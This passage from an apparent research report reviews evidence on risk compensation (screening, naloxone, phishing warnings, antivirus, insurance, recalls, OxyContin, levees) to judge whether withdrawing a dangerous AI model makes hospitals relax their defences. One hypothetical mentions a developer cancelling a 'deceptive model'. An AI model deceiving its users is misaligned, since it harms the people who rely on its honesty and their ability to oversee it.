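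The same was true after 11 years. The average score rose from 1.43 to 1.58 among people invited to screening and from 1.49 to 1.67 among the others. After adjustment, the invited group had fallen 0.05 points behind (plausible range 0.01 to 0.09), equivalent to one person in 20 having one fewer healthy habit. This analysis included only 42% of the trial's participants, so dropout could have affected the result.

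It isn't clear that reassurance caused the gap. People whose examination found something did worse than those with clean results, by 0.16 points, and reassurance should have had the opposite effect. They may have felt that the doctors had already dealt with the danger, or they may have differed from the start, since test results weren't randomly assigned. Paula Berstad, the lead author, says in *Bowel Cancer Screening May Have Small Unwanted Lifestyle Effect* that the effect is too small to matter clinically but could affect the health of a whole population.

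A Finnish study found no such effect. *Aspects of Lifestyle and Symptoms in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Helander, 2022) compared about 2,500 people randomly chosen for screening at age 60 with about 2,400 who weren't chosen. Over two years, both groups' habits got slightly worse, to the same degree. Finland used a stool test, which people do at home and may find less memorable than a camera examination. The follow-up was also much shorter than in Norway, although the Norwegian gap had already appeared after three years.

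Smokers who have a lung scan could take a clear result as permission to continue. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* calls this the "license to smoke", and notes that in some studies, up to half of the patients said they felt less motivated to quit after screening. But *Lung Cancer Screening With Low-Dose CT* lists five studies that found no sign that people smoked more afterward. Smokers can lose motivation to quit without smoking more, and many of these smokers might not have quit anyway.

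For the hospital, a withdrawal is an even weaker all clear than any of these tests, because nobody has examined its network.

### The dispute over naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if given in time. American states made it easier to obtain at different times, and Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effects. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall fall in deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. Doleac and Mukherjee suggested that people had taken more risks with opioids because an overdose had become less likely to kill them.

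Even if the estimates are right, they don't isolate risk compensation. As Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge, someone saved by naloxone can go on using opioids and overdose again, which adds an emergency visit even though nobody has become more reckless. A bystander who gives naloxone may also call an ambulance for someone who would otherwise have died at home.

In *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?*, Frank, Humphreys and Pollack (2018) questioned the estimates themselves. They objected that passing a law doesn't itself supply people with naloxone, so the law's date is a poor guide to when they could get it. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was also spreading at the time and reached some regions before others. If it arrived in the Midwest at about the same time as the laws, deaths it caused could look like an effect of the laws when states were compared.

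Rees and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, compared states in a similar way and found that deaths fell by 9–11% after the laws. Their data ended in 2014, before the worst of the fentanyl epidemic. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) separated the laws by type and found that deaths fell substantially where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, but not under weaker laws. This supports the complaint that "a naloxone law" can mean very different things. The claim of extra risk taking remains unproven, but the dispute also makes it unwise to cite naloxone as an established case of people not compensating.

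### The cost of waiting for proof

Rojas Castro and colleagues object that people have used the fear of risk compensation against many useful measures, including the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment, needle exchanges, the morning-after pill and the HPV vaccine. In 2015, when PrEP already had strong trial results and a recommendation from the World Health Organization, some writers still argued that officials needed to know more about people's "own responsibility to use a condom" before offering it. Rojas Castro and colleagues think such arguments come more from moral judgments about sex than from evidence of harm.

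Waiting to offer protection can lead to many preventable infections. In the trials that O Murchu and colleagues combined, men who have sex with men had about three fewer HIV infections per 100 people per year if they were on PrEP. Withholding it for a year from 1,000 men at similar risk would lead to about 30 preventable infections. The expert review of circumcision models estimated that every 5 to 15 operations would prevent one infection over ten years, so turning away 1,000 men would lead to roughly 70 to 200 more infections over that period. By comparison, the harm from compensation among PrEP users is mostly infections like chlamydia, which doctors can usually cure.

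But a precaution can still be worth using even if it leads people to take more risks. The researchers who lowered their estimate of circumcision's protective effect from 60% to 50% still concluded that it could save money, and their estimate was more believable because they had allowed for riskier behavior. Traeger and colleagues found more infections among PrEP users but didn't recommend withholding the pills. They recommended regular testing, treatment and continued encouragement to use condoms.

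An AI developer would make the same kind of mistake if it released a dangerous model because cancelling it might make hospitals complacent. The hospitals would then face attacks that use the model, and they might not patch their software any faster.

Surveying people can itself make them less likely to attend screening, though. In the Finnish program, 57% of the people who had received a questionnaire about their lifestyle and symptoms took their first screening test, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. The gap remained four years later, in the third round of screening. Researchers who want to know whether a model withdrawal makes security staff less careful might do better to collect existing patching records than to survey the staff.

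## Do security tools make users and firms less careful?

Security tools may make some people less careful, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from surveys and laboratory studies. In a field experiment with more than 14,000 employees, warnings on phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) cut clicks by about two thirds. A training page meant to make people at the same company more careful made them less careful.

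### Why carelessness is hard to measure

To test risk homeostasis, researchers would have to change how much danger people feel, record what they do next, and show that they are returning to a personal target level of risk. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, doubt that anyone can do this. Researchers can't observe the target, and people may not know they have one. A realistic test would also have to let people endanger their own files and money, which an ethics board would probably refuse. Lending participants a computer removes that danger. In one experiment the paper describes, participants ignored security warnings because the laptop belonged to the researchers.

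Surveys avoid the ethical problem, but they measure what people say they intend to do rather than what they do. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 176 people and found that those who felt well protected by technology had less intention of following security rules. This looks like risk compensation, but people know which answer is the "good" one and may hide their carelessness. The link also ran through people's sense of control, so they may have been responding to feeling capable rather than safe.

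Renaud and Warkentin conclude that no realistic and ethical experiment could isolate risk homeostasis. But it is easier to measure how much people offset a tool's protection by being less careful, because that doesn't require finding anyone's target level of risk. A company can count clicks on fake phishing emails with and without a new tool. Renaud and Warkentin suggest comparing two similar organizations, one of which has a better email filter and tells its staff so, although no two organizations are quite alike.

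Random assignment within one study solves that problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tests an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. One group of 56 people saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. Another 59 got the emails in the same order but weren't told about AI, and 52 got them in random order. To test whether the verdicts made people less diligent, the researchers relabeled some malicious emails as harmless and gave a plausible reason for each. Researchers could similarly tell only some security staff about a withdrawal and count the attacks each group missed.

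### Antivirus software and the people who install it

Computers with antivirus software sometimes have more infections than computers without it. *Measuring Security Practices* followed 15,291 laptops and desktops on a university's residential network for six months in 2018. Among the Windows machines, 7% of those with antivirus software were compromised, compared with 4% of those without it.

Reckless behavior could explain this, but so could differences between people who install antivirus software and people who don't. In the invented example below, the software cuts everyone's risk by a fifth and nobody changes their behavior. Heavy internet users make up 80% of people with the software and 20% of people without it.

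| | Heavy users' risk | Light users' risk | Risk across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With antivirus | 8% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Without antivirus | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |

The protected group has almost twice as many infections even though the software helps everyone in it. The campus data partly fit this explanation, since compromised computers visited more websites per week than clean ones. In *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) monitored 50 home users' laptops for four months and similarly found that people who used the network more, or shared files directly with strangers' computers, ran into more attacks.

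A compromise can also lead people to take more precautions, which can make the precautions themselves look dangerous. On the campus network, compromised computers installed Chrome updates faster than clean ones, but much of that speed came after the compromise, when the average delay before an update fell from 18.9 days to 14.2. An infection might likewise persuade someone to buy antivirus software, and a later survey would count that person as a protected user with an infection.

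Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, tried to rule this out. In his survey of 1,072 people, users of commercial antivirus software were more likely to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after he adjusted for people buying the software because of an incident, and for the software alerting them to incidents they would otherwise have missed. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use, which fits Wilde's idea that people who overrate a safety measure eventually correct their mistake. However, the incidents are self-reported, and his adjustments may not account for every difference between people who buy protection and people who don't.

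A more direct test is to look at what protected people do online. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Maier and colleagues analyzed households' internet traffic. Households that kept their antivirus software and operating systems up to date were about as likely as others to take risks such as visiting blacklisted websites. This is evidence against a large effect, but the comparison could miss a small one if cautious people are more likely to have the protection, as with bicycle helmets.

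Antivirus software may also be unlikely to cause risk compensation. As Renaud and Warkentin point out, it runs mostly out of sight, so users rarely notice that it has protected them. News of a withdrawn AI model is easier to notice, at least for a day or two.

### Warnings, filters and a training page that backfired

The best evidence on employees comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). Over 15 months, a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that they were in a study. The company randomly assigned each employee to see a short warning above these emails, a detailed warning or none. It also chose half of the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for one of the emails.

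Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, or on about 10% of the emails. Those with short warnings clicked 1,427 times and those with detailed warnings 1,289 times, both between 3% and 4% of the emails. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not statistically significant.

These figures don't rule out false reassurance, because every fake phishing email sent to the warning groups carried a warning. People who are used to warnings may trust an email that doesn't have one. To measure this, the company would have had to leave the warning off some of the fake emails and see whether the warning groups clicked on them more often than people who never saw warnings.

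The training page is better evidence that protection can backfire. Employees in the training group clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 in the group without it. They also went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. The page explained the trick and offered a video and quizzes, but employees did not have to read it.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Some may have thought that the company had just saved them from a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 invited employees completed the questionnaire, and Lain and colleagues didn't test whether the people who felt safe clicked more. Their explanation for the increase in clicks is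 therefore a guess, although the increase itself is well supported.

But the employees also had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, even though they knew the company had its own filters and security staff.

Marking messages as "external" gave hardly any protection in a phishing simulation covering 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital, although technical filters worked, according to heise online's *Study*. The label appears on every message from outside the hospital, so it does little to show which ones are dangerous, and staff may have stopped noticing it for that reason.

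People don't follow AI warnings blindly either. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), an AI system read conversations and warned users about likely scams. Users disagreed at least partly with about a third of its 270 scam warnings, but they chose a safe action 87% of the time. Even when they rejected a warning outright, they chose a safe action two thirds of the time. When users correctly recognized a scam, they usually did so later than the system. Someone who waited for a warning would therefore usually have done well, except when the system missed a scam.

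Relying on a tool can be sensible for the same reason. Using less of your own judgment is a mistake only if the tool does the job worse than you would, or if you trust it with something it doesn't check.

### What the padlock meant

The browser padlock is a well-known example of people trusting a tool for something it doesn't check. For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside a website's address when the connection was encrypted, so that nobody along the way could read or alter what the user sent. The padlock was not evidence that the site's owner was honest. A criminal can register an address that resembles a bank's, get a valid certificate for it, and receive the victim's password over an encrypted connection.

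Many people took the browser padlock icon to mean that a site was safe. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood what it meant. Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon, noting that nearly all phishing sites also displayed the padlock. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure.

This research measured what people understood, not how they behaved. Someone can misunderstand the padlock and still refuse to type a password into a strange website, and plenty of people never look at the icon. Renaud and Warkentin suggest future research on whether people buy more readily from unknown online shops if they believe that a regulator or the issuer of a "trust seal" is watching the shops, which would get closer to behavior.

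Someone who infers from the cancellation of one AI model that the remaining ones are safe makes a similar mistake.

### How much less often should a defender check?

Ordinary users mostly decide what to click, but a hospital's security team also decides how often to look for intruders already in its network. Some relaxation is reasonable when attacks become rarer, and a simple model gives a benchmark for how much.

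Suppose that intruders get in once every α days on average, each search for them costs c, and each day that an intruder goes unnoticed costs u. If the team searches every x days, an intruder stays hidden for about x/2 days on average. The daily cost is then

cost = c/x + ux/(2α)

and the cheapest interval between searches is

x = √(2αc/u)

If an intrusion occurs every 40 days, each search costs $200 and an undetected intrusion does $1,000 of damage a day, the team should search every four days. If the withdrawal of an AI model made intrusions 10% rarer, the best interval would rise to about 4.2 days, roughly five hours longer. Even if intrusions fell by half, the team should search every 5.7 days. A team that responded to a 10% reduction by searching once a week would be relaxing far too much.

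People don't follow this formula closely. In a laboratory experiment on monitoring for intrusions, participants monitored less well when they had extra security. The lapse was statistically significant but offset only part of the benefit of the extra security. Participants also changed how often they checked in response to recent incidents, even though the incidents were random.

### Cyber insurance

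Insurance against cyberattacks can create moral hazard. Suppose a security measure costs a hospital $100,000 a year and reduces its expected annual losses by $150,000. An uninsured hospital should buy it. If an insurer covers 80% of losses, the measure saves the hospital only $30,000, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy it.

The insurer can make the measure worthwhile again by charging less to hospitals that have it. In this example, any discount above $70,000 would be enough, and the insurer could afford one because the measure saves it $120,000 in expected claims. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* explains that if insurers can observe a firm's security perfectly, insurance should increase spending on protection, because firms want the lower premium. Policies may also exclude losses caused by a failure to maintain reasonable security.

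*Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) points out that an insurer can look at what a firm has invested in security but can't use that to predict what the firm will do once insured. An audit in January might confirm that a hospital has software for installing fixes quickly, but it can't show whether staff will put off using it in June.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance could make the developers of the most capable AI models safer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, monitor them, require safety standards and fund safety research. They can also fail, for example by charging too little to win customers or by encouraging firms to meet formal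 requirements without becoming safer. Trout sees the most potential in insuring against catastrophic accidents, but thinks governments would need to require suitable coverage because the market is unlikely to provide it on its own.

Trout distinguishes between a firm's level of *activity*, or how much it does something risky, and its level of *care*, or how cautiously it does it. A driver's activity is the number of miles driven, and care is how safely they drive each mile. Renaud and Warkentin cite a study that gives an example of a change in activity. People were more willing to use credit cards online because banks would refund fraudulent charges. They may have been just as careful with each purchase, and the extra shopping was probably good for them.

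A withdrawal could also lead people to use more AI without becoming less careful with it. Suppose a hospital uses ten AI agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident. Reassured that the developer has cancelled a deceptive model, the hospital adds five more agents and supervises each one as closely as before. Its expected number of incidents rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per year. A study that measured only the quality of supervision would not detect this increase.

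There seems to be little good evidence on whether firms with cyber insurance take less care, and the arguments are mostly theoretical. Comparing insured and uninsured firms could mislead in either direction. Firms that expect attacks have more reason to buy insurance, which would make insurance look harmful, while insurers may turn away firms with weak security, which would make it look protective. A better study would track how quickly firms patched their software before and after buying a policy, and compare them with similar firms that didn't buy one.

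Insurance could limit how much a hospital relaxes its other defenses after a developer withdraws an AI model. If the hospital's policy requires staff to install urgent security fixes within a week, that deadline still applies after the withdrawal. But staff could cut back on precautions that the policy doesn't mention or that the insurer never checks.

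## What happens to other precautions when an authority removes a hazard?

When a company or government removes a dangerous product, people often become warier of similar products. Many also switch to a substitute, which can be just as dangerous. The best evidence that people relax other precautions comes from flood defenses, where builders put up homes faster on land behind new levees (embankments that hold back a river).

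An authority removing a hazard is a closer parallel to an AI withdrawal than wearing a seat belt is, because someone other than the person at risk acts. A parent who reads about a toy recall, for example, usually knows only what the news reported. The parallel isn't exact, since most AI withdrawals stop a product before it reaches the public.

### The toy recalls of 2007

The number of toy recalls in the United States rose from 38 in 2006 to 82 in 2007. About half of the 2007 recalls were for lead, which can damage a young child's brain, and 95% involved toys made in China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied how shoppers responded. Stores take recalled toys off the shelves, and 78% of the toys recalled that year had already stopped selling, so any change in sales reflected what people thought about toys that had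 not been recalled.

Freedman and colleagues used a large consumer panel to track sales of baby and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. About half of all toy sales come at Christmas, so they compared the last three months of each year. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier. If shoppers had inferred that the toys left on sale were safe, those manufacturers should have kept their sales or gained customers.

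Freedman and colleagues say their data can't settle how much of this fall the recalls caused, because there was no similar group of toys that the scare hadn't affected. A weak economy probably wasn't the whole explanation, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43% in 2007. Unit sales across the whole toy market dropped by almost 13% from Christmas 2006, or by 25% after adjusting for sales earlier in each year. Spending fell by less than unit sales, so some parents may have bought fewer but more expensive toys.

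The two best-known cases suggest that shoppers were fairly selective. RC2 recalled wooden Thomas the Tank Engine trains, and Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures. The table compares Christmas sales in 2007 with 2006, after the same adjustment.

| Toys | Change in units sold |
|---|---|
| RC2's Thomas vehicles | Down 58.5% |
| Other companies' Thomas vehicles | Down 42.9% |
| Other companies' toys that were neither Thomas products nor vehicles | Down about 21% |
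| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets | Down 53% |
| Mattel's other Dora toys | Up slightly |
| Other companies' Dora toys | Up more than 40% |

Most Thomas toys are trains or train accessories, so a parent could reasonably suspect all of them, or might have forgotten which ones RC2 had recalled. The Dora range included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which have little in common with a painted figure. By the same reasoning, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra should make a customer warier of GPT-6 Astra than of an unrelated image generator.

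Publicity seems to have increased the effect of toy recalls on sales. Sales of the affected type of toy clearly fell when more than 100 news stories appeared in the month after a recall, and showed no detectable change when fewer than ten did. But the recalls with the heaviest coverage were all Mattel's, so it is hard to separate the effect of the news from that of the company's size.

People's stated plans did not predict their purchases well. In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China, but in the sales data, the share of toys made elsewhere stayed below 5% and didn't rise. Parents had few other toys to choose from, and some may not have checked the label.

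Buying fewer toys is also only one precaution. Sales figures don't measure whether parents searched the toy box for recalled trains, which would have done more to protect a child who was already chewing on one.

### Vioxx and the drugs that stayed on sale

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after tests showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks. Two similar drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, remained on sale. All three were COX-2 inhibitors, which were supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. Merck said its results didn't necessarily apply to the other two. In *The focus now shifts to COX-2 inhibitor class*, the rheumatologist Hayes Wilson went further and said the data on Celebrex and Bextra showed they were safe.

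Just over six months later, Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because it too appeared to raise the risk of heart attacks. The FDA also called for its strongest type of warning on Celebrex. Anyone who had assumed Bextra was safe because it was still on sale had been wrong.

Using prescription data from Medicaid, the American health program for people with low incomes, Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, estimated that Vioxx's withdrawal cut Bextra prescriptions by 52% but raised Celebrex prescriptions by about 16%. Prescriptions for older anti-inflammatory drugs rose by about 9%, and those for other pain relievers by 16%. The drop for Bextra may partly reflect concern about Bextra itself, because experts were already debating its risks early in 2005.

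Some people stopped treatment. Medicaid paid for about 7% fewer prescriptions across these groups of drugs in 2005 than in 2004, even though its prescriptions for all drugs rose. Collins and colleagues suggest that some patients overreacted and lost the benefit of drugs that would have helped them. A hospital that banned every AI tool after one withdrawal might likewise lose the benefit of useful tools.

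Those who switched needed a different precaution, such as a second drug to protect the stomach, because the older painkillers are more likely to cause stomach bleeding. *Withdrawal of COX-2 Inhibitor Rofecoxib and Valdecoxib* (2006), a conference abstract that uses the chemical names of Vioxx and Bextra, reports that prescriptions for the older painkillers rose by 38% after the withdrawals, but those for one common type of stomach protection rose by only 7%. Per thousand members of the health plan, that was about 5.3 extra painkiller prescriptions a month and 1.9 extra for stomach protection. Not every patient needs the second drug, and some may have bought it without a prescription. Still, patients and doctors might have reacted to the news about heart risks without thinking enough about the risk of stomach bleeding.

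Other drug withdrawals have had mixed effects on the use of competing drugs. Collins and colleagues describe research by Cawley and Rizzo on seven drugs withdrawn between 1997 and 2001. In most cases, people also used less of the other drugs in the same class, but competing heartburn and cholesterol drugs gained users. Cawley and Rizzo argue that competitors are more likely to gain when the withdrawn drug had a large market share, few substitutes, and a danger that its competitors didn't share.

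### Car recalls and unfinished repairs

The evidence on car recalls is less consistent. Freedman and colleagues cite two studies from the early 1980s in which recalls reduced demand for the affected model and for similar-sized cars from other manufacturers. Collins and colleagues cite later research that found no effect on competitors. None of these studies measured how carefully people drove.

A car recall also depends on the owner, who has to take the car to a dealer. In the United States, the *completion rate*, or the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired, has typically been roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. Some owners never get the recall letter, especially if they bought the car used, and others decide that the repair isn't worth the time. So we can't treat every missed repair as a sign of false reassurance.

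The fewer recalled cars are repaired, the more easily carelessness can cancel the recall's benefit. Suppose a defect causes 100 crashes a year and dealers can fix it completely. If owners bring in 70% of the cars, the defect will still cause 30 crashes a year. People who assume the recall has made all the cars safe will underestimate the danger, and they could include someone buying an unrepaired car. Recalling an AI model that people have already downloaded would have the same weakness, and attackers would not give up their copies.

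Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, conclude that American vehicle recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall road safety, although the road safety agency had recently been recalling vehicles faster than dealers sold new ones. This doesn't show that drivers became careless, because most crashes have causes other than vehicle defects, and even a perfect repair program might barely change the national figures.

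The agency itself did reduce another precaution. By the mid-1980s it had mostly stopped writing new safety rules and was concentrating on recalls. Mashaw and Harfst attribute this to courts and politicians who resisted rules and accepted recalls, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have felt safer.

### OxyContin and heroin

Substitution caused far more harm after the American drug company Purdue Pharma changed its opioid painkiller OxyContin. The original pill released its dose over 12 hours, but people who crushed it could swallow, snort or inject the whole dose at once. In 2010, Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve and stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years, but deaths involving heroin, a closely related drug, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

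To find out whether the new pill caused this rise, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. The new pill should have had a greater effect in states with more misuse. Before 2010, heroin deaths were at similar levels and followed similar trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Starting the year after the change, they rose more in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse caused by the change led to about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

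Other drug policies were changing at the same time, so Alpert and colleagues ran further checks. The result held when they left out Florida, which had closed many clinics that prescribed opioids too freely. Heroin deaths also tracked earlier misuse of OxyContin rather than misuse of painkillers in general, as one would expect if the new pill was responsible.

Alpert and colleagues calculate that the change could account for as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They get this upper estimate by extrapolating from differences between states to the whole country. Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review that the change was not a main cause of the heroin epidemic, since heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but point out that it can't explain why deaths began to rise so sharply in 2010.

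The reformulated OxyContin pill had no net effect on total overdose deaths, at least in the first few years. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period it also stimulated the growth of illegal drug markets. Some benefit may take longer to appear. In a summary published by the American Economic Association, Alpert notes that fewer people may start misusing opioids if the pills are harder to abuse.

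### Why substitution needs a different remedy

People who moved from OxyContin to heroin still wanted or needed an opioid, and the old pill was no longer available. They hadn't necessarily concluded that the danger was over. Alpert and colleagues describe a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs.

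Better information can correct complacency, but warning these users that heroin is dangerous would have added little to what they knew. Treatment for addiction addresses the reason they were looking for a substitute. Authorities can also provide a safer alternative or restrict the obvious substitutes at the same time, although a drug that is already illegal is hard to restrict further.

A minority of users can cancel the benefit of removing a drug by switching to a deadlier substitute, without anyone becoming less careful in other ways. If the substitute is four times as deadly as the original, the benefit disappears once a quarter of users switch to it, even if everyone else gives up the drug completely.

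The replacement of bisphenol A (BPA) shows that the two problems can also occur together. Manufacturers used BPA, which can imitate the hormone estrogen, in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. After regulators banned it from baby bottles and customers began to avoid it, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which are chemically similar. Laboratory studies have found that these can affect hormones too. A parent who saw "BPA-free" on a bottle might then have worried less about what was in it. A more informative label would correct the parent's mistake but would not stop the substitution, which a rule covering the whole family of chemicals would prevent.

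AI withdrawals could also cause both substitution and complacency, but in different people. An attacker who can't get one model can use another, while the hospital might relax its other defenses because it thinks the attacker has lost something important. In the earlier formula for losses, substitution reduces *x*, the share of harm that the withdrawal removes, and complacency reduces *d*, the share that other defenses stop.

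The hospital in the earlier example has defenses that stop 80% of the harm. A withdrawal that removes 10% of the attacks should cut its losses from 200 units to 180. If attackers replace half of the removed attacks by using another model, the losses rise to 190. If the hospital's defenses then slip from 80% to 79%, the losses reach 199.5, and almost all of the benefit is gone. A frank announcement might keep the defenses from slipping, but it would not stop attackers from switching models.

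### Building behind a levee

The levee effect is probably the best-documented case of people taking more risk because somebody else protects them. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind it, and a flood too big for the levee then does more damage. According to *Sociohydrology*, the geographer Gilbert White identified the problem in the 1940s, when he criticized the United States for relying too heavily on flood defenses.

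*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* describes an example from Bangladesh. After the authorities built levees at the village of Char Jabbar in 1964, many people moved in behind them. A cyclone in 1970 sent water over the levees, and the flooding killed about 6,000 people. We can't tell from one disaster how many of them would have lived somewhere equally dangerous without the levees.

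Studies of American levees give a better idea of the size of the effect. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades, though it weakened with time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of land-use data. It found that towns expanded faster on the protected land after a levee went up, and that the increase was larger than in the surrounding counties.

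This additional building doesn't by itself mean that anyone was complacent. The land is safer, so it makes sense to use more of it. Suppose 100 homes each face a 1% chance of flooding every year and a levee cuts this to 0.2%. The expected number of flooded homes falls from 1 a year to 0.2. If the levee attracts 50 more homes, the number is 0.3, so the offset is only 12.5%. The levee would have to attract 400 more homes before it stopped reducing the average loss. (The 50% that Georgic and Klaiber found applies to the pace of new building, so the total number of homes grows more slowly than in this example.)

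The same 50 homes matter much more if the levee is weak. If it cuts the yearly chance of a flood only to 0.8%, an average of 1.2 of the 150 homes flood each year, which is worse than with no levee. Whether the levee is strong or weak, water that comes over the top floods all 150 homes at once.

Levees can also change the flood risk directly, so a bad outcome behind one isn't always caused by people relaxing their precautions. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Mississippi River system in which levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year in one district but increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them.

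Building behind levees can also result from changed rules rather than a feeling of safety. In *Unnatural Disaster*, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that once a levee meets the standards of the federal flood insurance program, the special rules for building on a floodplain no longer apply behind it. A builder who put up ordinary houses there may have been following the rules without thinking about floods. Hospitals could have the same problem if they tie precautions to an official threat level. Staff would stop same-day patching when someone lowered the level, even if they thought the danger remained.

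Rules can also discourage people from relaxing other precautions. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect had weakened and then reversed in the United States, and they suggest that laws on floodplain development caused the change. Their method can't prove this because town growth has many causes. In some of the counties they examined, growth slowed after the levee was built.

Lin, McDermott and Michaels doubt that false reassurance explains much of the building in risky places. They found that new construction on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States between 1990 and 2010 was about as common in places exposed to rising seas as in safer ones. In densely built areas, it was more common in the exposed places. They argue that moral hazard and poor information can't easily account for this pattern, and that people accept the risk in order to live near a city. Their study covers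 coasts in general, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a new levee speeds up building.

Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that since about 2000, US developers have built less on floodplains overall than one would expect from the appeal of living near water and the number of towns on rivers.

Official flood maps mark the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and stricter rules apply inside the line. The maps could also lead people to think that land just outside the line is safe, although it can flood too. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, found that 24% of developed land in the counties they studied was outside the line but within 250 meters of it. Buildings and other development covered 15% of this strip, compared with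 6% of the floodplain and 4% of the land more than two kilometers away.

This looks like implied safety, but older settlement could account for most of the concentration, since many towns grew up beside rivers long before anyone drew the maps. By their own figures, the developed area grew from 2001 to 2019 by 18% in the strip next to the floodplain and by 17–20% in all the zones outside it. If the maps were attracting builders to the edge, the strip should have grown faster than land farther away.

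### When people become alarmed, switch or relax

Alarm was most likely when people could see how the same danger might affect the remaining products. Lead paint was a problem across the toy industry, and Bextra worked in much the same way as Vioxx. Heavy news coverage probably added to the alarm, and so did the ease of cutting back, since a parent could buy a book instead of a toy. This fits the earlier expectation that an AI withdrawal will cause more alarm if people believe other models share the fault.

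People switched when they still wanted what the product gave them and could get something similar. Some Vioxx patients switched to something less dangerous, while many OxyContin users switched to something more dangerous. To judge whether a removal worked, researchers therefore have to measure the harm from the substitutes as well as the amount of switching.

The clearest case of people relaxing other precautions was behind levees, where the protection was visible and lasted for decades. Landowners could also make money by relaxing precautions, the rules sometimes became looser too, and years might pass before a flood exposed a mistake. Most AI withdrawals are less visible and don't last as long, but a hospital can also save money by relaxing its other defenses, and it might not find out for years that this was a mistake.

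These patterns come from a handful of cases, and researchers tend to study the famous ones, so it is better to treat them as predictions than as rules. They suggest watching decisions that are hard to reverse. A hospital that patches a week late can catch up the following week. But if it cancels a two-year project to divide up its network because a dangerous model has been withdrawn, it will still be exposed long after the next model arrives, like a town that has built behind a levee.

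## Does one visible measure reduce support for further measures?

A visible measure can make people less willing to support further ones, but the evidence comes mostly from surveys about hypothetical policies. The drop is often small, and several studies found none. After England began charging for plastic bags, support for other charges on plastic waste went up.

Banning one AI model could weaken support for further regulation. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require outside testing of every powerful model, and the government then bans one notorious model. Some voters may feel that the problem has been dealt with, and a wavering legislator can point to the ban as proof of action. The bill could then fail, even though the ban covers only one of the models the bill would have covered.

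### Edelman's quiet public

The political scientist Murray Edelman made the classic version of this argument in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960). He distinguished between wanting resources, such as money or freedom to act, and wanting symbols which suggest that a threat is under control. A small, organized group, such as the companies in an industry, knows which clauses of a law affect it and keeps pressing for changes. The wider public knows less about the details and may stop pressing once a reassuring law has passed. Edelman also expected the clauses with the least practical effect to get the most publicity, according to passages from his 1964 book quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010).

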